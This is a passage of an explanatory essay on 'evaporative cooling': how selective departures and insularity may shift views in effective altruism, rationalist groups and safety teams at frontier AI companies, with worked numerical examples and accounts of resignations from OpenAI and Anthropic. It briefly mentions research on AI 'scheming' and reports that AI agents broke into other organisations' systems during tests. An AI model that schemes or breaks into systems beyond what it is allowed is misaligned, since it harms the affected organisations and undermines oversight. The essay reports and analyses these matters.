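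There is still reason to expect selective exit to favour AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* finds that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of a person's priorities, and highly engaged members have long leaned towards longtermist causes. If less engaged members leave first, for whatever reason, the average priorities of those who remain shift towards AI. The surveys are consistent with this but cannot show that it happened, because nobody recorded the priorities of the people who left.

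### Who stays for the whole argument

A group can also fill up with believers if the doubters never join. In a blog post, the economist Philip Trammell described how this might happen with AI risk. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his post at length on LessWrong.

Trammell imagines people hearing a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. How compelling the arguments seem to each person depends on their true strength plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Those who find the arguments weak lose interest. The others state their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to continue. After a few rounds, most of the people still involved believe the claim. But only people who happened to find the early arguments compelling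 heard the later ones, and a random group made to hear every round might mostly remain unconvinced.

The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose there are ten steps, each step convinces nine in ten of the people who hear it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Of 1,000 people who start, about 387 hear the tenth step and 349 accept it. Ninety per cent of those who heard the whole case believe it, but they are only 35 per cent of those who began. The 651 sceptics stopped at ten different steps, and a believer can truthfully tell each of them that nine in ten people who heard the step they rejected accepted it.

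The numbers would be the same whether the conclusion is true or false. The 90 per cent figure measures only how persuasive the last step is. Agreement among people who have "engaged with the arguments" is therefore poor evidence for the arguments, though the filter is not evidence against them either. To learn how persuasive the whole case is to an ordinary listener, researchers would have to pick people at random and pay them to hear all of it.

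Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, replied that the quality of the objections matters more than the number of people who agree. He had once held back from accepting AI risk because he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. Over four years he read the critics, and he came to take their scepticism less seriously because many of them seemed not to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence, but thought the filter was too hard to remove for them to be strong evidence. Raemon's method is still better than counting how many people agree, but a person who has accepted nine steps of an argument is not an impartial judge of someone who stopped at the second.

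Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that people drop out at one particular argument. He thought they more often sample many arguments and get fed up with the whole subject, though he expected this to make little difference. Noosphere89 also reported a suggestion from the writer 1a3orn that weak or off-putting early arguments may protect a belief system by driving away the people who would have refuted the later ones. Advance-fee scams work this way, using implausible emails that only credulous people answer. A movement could develop the same structure even if everyone in it were honest.

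In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute, complained that these arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and effort that rested on them. He thought very few sceptical experts had worked through them and written down their objections. Trammell's filter would help to explain this shortage of written objections, since an expert who finds the opening weak has little reason to spend months on the rest. The shortage may have eased since then. By 2025, Raemon had seen some critics engage with most of the real points, although they had not changed his mind about the danger.

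### Small groups and demanding standards

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gives departures a larger role in explaining the worst behaviour around EA and the rationalists, such as the fraud at FTX and the actions of groups like the Zizians. Prosecutors have accused some members of the Zizians, a small group, of murder. In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, Habryka (2023) starts from the desire to fit in. He believes about nine in ten people would adopt extreme beliefs or do serious wrong if the people around them rewarded it.

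In Habryka's account, a fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as helping as many people as possible. Members earn respect by showing that they meet it. If they are insecure, or compete for limited money or positions, they try to outdo one another. Those who do not want to keep up leave, which raises the standard for those who remain, and the competition starts again. In Yudkowsky's account, the members who stay become more extreme because they hear fewer objections, whereas in Habryka's they may privately think the standard absurd but act on guesses about what everyone else expects.

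He thinks FTX went through many rounds of this, as the company pushed out anyone who was not "extremely hardcore" and left the others afraid of being next. That is closer to Yudkowsky's warning about expulsions than to members leaving after a scandal. On his account, the process also helped cause the collapse, whereas the 2022 post described it as happening afterwards.

Habryka credits the hypothesis with no more than 50 per cent of the explanation for these cases. Comments on the LessWrong copy of his post support his caution. One reader found the passage on FTX too vague to compare with the facts, and another thought FTX looked like an ordinary financial crime. A third blamed Bankman-Fried's personal beliefs, arguing that he had publicly defended taking repeated double-or-nothing bets and that a person who believes in doing so needs no social pressure to gamble with other people's money.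 In this reader's experience, people who join a group to fit in are the ones who stay sane. Habryka offers no records of who left FTX, when and why, which would help to decide between these explanations.

The theory may fit small groups better than the wider movement. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes the rationalist community as a whole as "remarkably functional". Its author is a rationalist who spoke to ten people associated with the cult-like groups. When the most extreme members leave to found their own group, the remaining community becomes slightly more moderate. Habryka's advice is also mostly about small groups. He recommends belonging to more than one community, avoiding steep differences in status, and running surveys so members can learn what others really think.

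### Dropping the name

Since FTX collapsed, many people who used to call themselves effective altruists have begun to say only that they work on AI safety. Some local and university groups have changed their names to match, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of EA, has made AI its focus. Some people drop the label to distance themselves from the scandals, and others because they think association with a niche moral philosophy gets in the way of political alliances. In the late 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 31 per cent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas.

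If the people who stop identifying with EA are those most focused on AI, the movement becomes less focused on AI even as more of its former members work on it. Suppose 40 members in 100 work mainly on AI and 20 of them stop identifying with EA. The AI share falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent (20 out of 80). There was no sign of this by 2024, when the average priority given to AI risk was still rising. One possible reason is that people who no longer use the label still answer the survey.

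Someone who starts calling themselves an AI safety researcher instead of an effective altruist may keep the same office, funder and friends, in which case the new name changes very little. The loss would be real if they stopped meeting people who work on malaria or factory farming, who might ask whether another AI project is the best use of the money. For the purposes of evaporative cooling, those people are moderates about AI, however zealous they are about their own causes.

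AI safety organisations could also become more moderate. If they recruit for conventional expertise and political connections, the new staff may care less about extinction, and the employees who care most may dislike the change and resign. The average concern about extinction would then fall with each departure, an outcome some EAs fear.

### Insularity and growth

Critics of AI safety research more often worry that it is closed to outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which a small group of donors with ties to EA funds much of the work, and researchers live with, date and hire one another. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which if anything makes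 the criticism more credible.

Many researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, without formal peer review. Applicants to the Alignment Forum must win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual academic venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

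This arrangement can cause problems even if nobody leaves, because controlling who enters maintains the limited pool of arguments that Sunstein described. Transformer cites a group of researchers who see a risk of groupthink in studies of "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals), because a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers. There are also good reasons for the arrangement, since the field moves quickly and even fast academic conferences take about three months to publish a result. The article contains no measurements of how researchers' views have changed, so although it shows conditions in which a group could become more extreme, it doesn't show that this one has.

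Growth can offset the effect of selective departures. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. In an imaginary field of 1,000 people whose average concern about AI catastrophe is 8 out of 10, the mean would rise to about 8.2 if 50 people who average 5 left. If 300 newcomers who average 7 then arrived, it would fall to about 7.9, slightly below where it started. Newcomers who average 9 would instead raise it to about 8.4.

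Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whom the field lets in. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, so most of those extra applicants never become members, and mentors who prefer people who already share their outlook could select a uniform class from a varied pool. New researchers also depend on senior ones for jobs and funding, so they may be slow to say that the people who hired them are wrong, even though their views count equally in an average of the group's beliefs.

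## Departures of safety-minded staff from AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, employ many people who believe those models could cause a catastrophe. If the most worried of them quit, those who remain and their replacements may do less to restrain the company. Commenters on EA and rationalist forums have made this argument under the name "evaporative cooling". One of them, writing after a run of resignations from OpenAI, reasoned that if someone turns down a job there, it goes to the next candidate, who probably cares less about safety. The person who turned it down may then fail to find funding for safety work elsewhere. Another commenter, writing about the staff who make the models more capable rather than the safety teams, said most of them seemed confused or callous and worried that the exceptions would feel the most pressure to leave.

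### How a company differs from a cult

In Yudkowsky's example of a cult, the doubters leave first. But people who resign from an AI company over safety are often among its firmest believers in the danger. Their departure lowers the average level of alarm about AI, as the departure of members 9 and 10 did in the group of ten. It also raises average confidence that the company should press ahead, because they are the moderates on that question. Both changes leave the company with less internal resistance to building quickly.

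Hiring replacements may do little to restore the share of employees who put safety first. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees put safety first, and 50 of those 100 leave. If the company replaces them from a pool in which 4 per cent of people put safety first, it hires two such people, and the share falls from 10 per cent to 5.2 per cent. Even a pool that matches the original staff, at 10 per cent, would supply only five.

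| What happens | Staff who put safety first | All staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before anyone leaves | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50 leave, replaced from a 4% pool | 52 | 1,000 | 5.2% |
| 50 leave, replaced from a 10% pool | 55 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 50 leave, replaced from an 80% pool | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Nobody leaves, 4,000 join from a 4% pool | 260 | 5,000 | 5.2% |

The 80 per cent pool is included because the answer depends on which jobs the leavers held. Most applicants to safety teams care about safety, and the companies cannot hire them all. So a company that loses a safety researcher can probably find another, provided it keeps the post open. If it loses an engineer who trains models and worries about safety, the replacement is less likely to share that concern.

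Growth can lower the share of employees who put safety first as much as resignations can. If a company where that share is 10 per cent expands fivefold by hiring from a pool where it is 4 per cent, the share falls to 5.2 per cent even if nobody leaves. A long list of departures can also mislead, because people leave AI companies for many reasons. If half of all 1,000 employees left, including 50 of the 100 who put safety first, the share among those remaining would still be 10 per cent. In 2024 one observer asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to OpenAI's safety work, and over 70 per cent of those named had left. A reader who asked one chatbot the same question about capabilities research got 60 per cent. This very crude check suggests that much of the turnover was unrelated to safety.

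Headcounts also don't measure influence. A cult's fervour is more or less that of its members, but a company's executives can overrule concerns that most staff share or act on concerns that only a few raise. Staff still have some power because they can object in reviews, refuse work, warn outsiders and interview recruits. If applicants choose employers that seem to suit them, as Schneider argued, fewer safety-minded people will also apply to a company with a reputation for neglecting safety.

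### Who left, and where they went

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had co-led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never given the team the resources it had promised.

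In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the company in April. By his count, about 16 remained of the about 30 people there who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work). Kokotajlo did not think the others had coordinated their departures. He described "people sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

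Fourteen departures from a company of 1,000 could lower the share of safety-first staff by at most 1.4 percentage points. The loss of two team leaders probably mattered more than the number of departures. Kokotajlo also pointed to an earlier change in leadership, in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned days later, and three board members who focused on safety lost their seats. If OpenAI became less cautious in 2024, the change in the board may explain more of that shift than the resignations do. It may also explain the resignations.

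Kokotajlo warned the people who stayed about groupthink, though he didn't use the term "evaporative cooling". He told Goldman that the majority's opinion and staff's incentives both shape which views count as reasonable at a company. He was not surprised that AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race. The majority's influence resembles Sunstein's social comparison. The incentives would push staff the same way even if nobody left.

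Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. In January 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) described Anthropic as still pulling alignment researchers away from OpenAI. So the people who leave one company may regroup at another. If 50 safety-first employees move between two companies like the one in the table, the safety-first share of staff falls from 10 to 5.2 per cent at the first and rises from 10 to about 14 per cent at the second. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the least careful company or the leading one. When someone on an EA forum proposed steering talented people to Anthropic so that a safer company would win, another participant replied that OpenAI had started in much the same way.

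Staff have since resigned from Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in February 2026, writing that he had often found it hard to "truly let our values govern our actions". The company told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

The departure that drew the most notice was Jacob Coxon's, in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He was therefore one of the capabilities staff whom the second commenter wanted to keep. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling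 with our lives'*). He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026).

Coxon's contrast would be expected if worried people had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for years. But it is one man's impression, and he knew the two companies at different times. Anthropic has also presented itself from early on as the company most concerned with safety, which would attract worried applicants even if nobody had left OpenAI.

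Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic's incidents have been less severe than OpenAI's partly because of luck. He wants stricter rules on how companies report safety incidents, and he wants outsiders to verify that companies meet minimum safety standards.

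IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three dismissed researchers said their firing could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. If they are right, OpenAI's staff could voice fewer concerns without becoming less worried, much as the libertarians on Yudkowsky's mailing list stopped posting before they had all left. Neither a survey of private opinions nor a count of remaining staff would show this change.

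### Whether to stay

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded employees to quit. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, addressed the researchers he had trained. He acknowledges "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

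Bengio also offers his own career as a warning. He writes that for years he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the work unsafe, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing what he loved. This is cognitive dissonance in someone who stayed, and it can happen without anyone leaving. Bengio has a stake in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and says that it and similar organisations lack people. His appeal is therefore partly an effort to recruit, though that doesn't make him wrong.

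One argument for staying concerns who would replace those who leave. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Others who defend working at these companies argue that much safety research needs unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. Insiders can also share their findings with the people who build the next model without first having to persuade another organisation.

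Some defenders of staying do not deny Bengio's point about self-deception. The commenter who worried about OpenAI expected anyone who joined such a company to absorb some of its outlook, but also to pass on some of their own. If the 50 would-be leavers in the example stay and 20 of them gradually stop putting safety first, the company still has 80 people who do, against 52 if all 50 leave and it hires from the 4 per cent pool. By headcount alone, staying is worse only if at least 49 of the 50 stop putting safety first.

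But the number of safety-minded staff matters only if they restrain the company, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether they do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on an EA forum, argues that every frontier company is pursuing AI that improves itself, and that research that does not serve this goal is "strongly selected against". If so, safety researchers who stay may mostly produce work that the company would have wanted anyway, and the company loses little restraint when they leave. Coxon's view was less harsh. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

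I also think the replacement argument is fairly strong for an individual deciding alone but much weaker as advice to a group, and Bengio was writing to all 100 safety-first employees. Each of them can truthfully say that a successor would probably care less about safety, and if they all stay for that reason, the company keeps its full staff and builds at full speed. If 100 experienced researchers left together, the company might struggle to find comparable replacements, which could slow it down more than any single resignation would. But a mass departure that failed to slow the company would remove nearly all of its internal critics. The argument rests on a guess about how easily these companies can hire.

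Benton's move to METR avoids part of the dilemma, since he is continuing his safety work and Anthropic may be able to fill his old job with somebody who shares his concerns. He doubts that the public will support slowing AI down while it cannot see what the companies are building, and he joined METR to help make independent checks possible.

### The people who stayed

Several people still employed at Anthropic stressed the danger of AI, which would be surprising if departures had removed most of the worried staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied to Coxon's post, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as people intend). Nolan reports that Samuel Marks,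 who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Two outspoken team leaders may not represent Anthropic's staff, but their replies suggest that those who leave and those who stay are similarly alarmed about AI. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about whether a relatively careful company should keep building AI because a less careful one otherwise will. Suppose 100 employees rate that argument at 6.5 out of 10 on average, and the ten who leave rate it at 2. The average among the other 90 rises to 7, even if their alarm about AI doesn't change. Evaporative cooling could therefore make the remaining staff surer that they have to continue, even while everyone remains terrified of AI.

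In July 2026, 1,386 staff of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in August 2024, also signed from their new companies. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". So two years after Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI still had openly alarmed employees.

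This is only weak evidence against the idea that the 2024 departures silenced the industry. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, and an employee runs little risk by signing what the chief executive has signed. The total also doesn't show how many declined. Most importantly, AI had become more capable in those two years. Matthew Rahtz, who evaluates AI capabilities at Google, commented that even after three years in that work, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". If many people became more worried because of what AI could now do, their change of mind could easily have outweighed the loss of a few dozen colleagues.

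### Resigning in public

A public resignation combines Hirschman's exit and voice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Such a warning is more convincing if the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation.

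A company can try to stop departing staff from criticising it. In 2024 OpenAI's exit paperwork included a promise never to criticise the company, and staff who refused to sign were told they could lose their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman apologised after journalists exposed the terms, and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Where such agreements hold, a resignation removes a critic from the company without freeing that person to criticise it publicly, which is the worst outcome for anyone who hopes that resignations will act as a check.

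Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Earlier resignations by much better-known people drew far less attention, so his message alone cannot explain the response. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects (2026), calls the resignation a "fairly innocuous event" that came in a very different environment. By September, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so readers had reason to take a warning seriously. The most quoted number in the story came from Hubinger's reply, and he could describe the state of Anthropic's safety work first-hand because he still ran part of it. Some of the attention credited to Coxon's exit was therefore due to Hubinger, who had stayed at the company.

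OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious in one respect. By early September both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done, partly because of the July statement, according to Nolan. One would expect the opposite from companies that had been losing their most cautious people. But the companies would have had to respond to the break-ins even if nobody had resigned.

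By contrast, OpenAI had reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, in August (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Such a reorganisation can weaken safety work even if nobody resigns, or it can prompt resignations that people later blame for the weakness. Isolating the effect of departures would require knowing how OpenAI would have handled the same incidents if its former staff had stayed. Anthropic cannot serve as the comparison because some of the people who left OpenAI went to work there, so their moves changed both companies.
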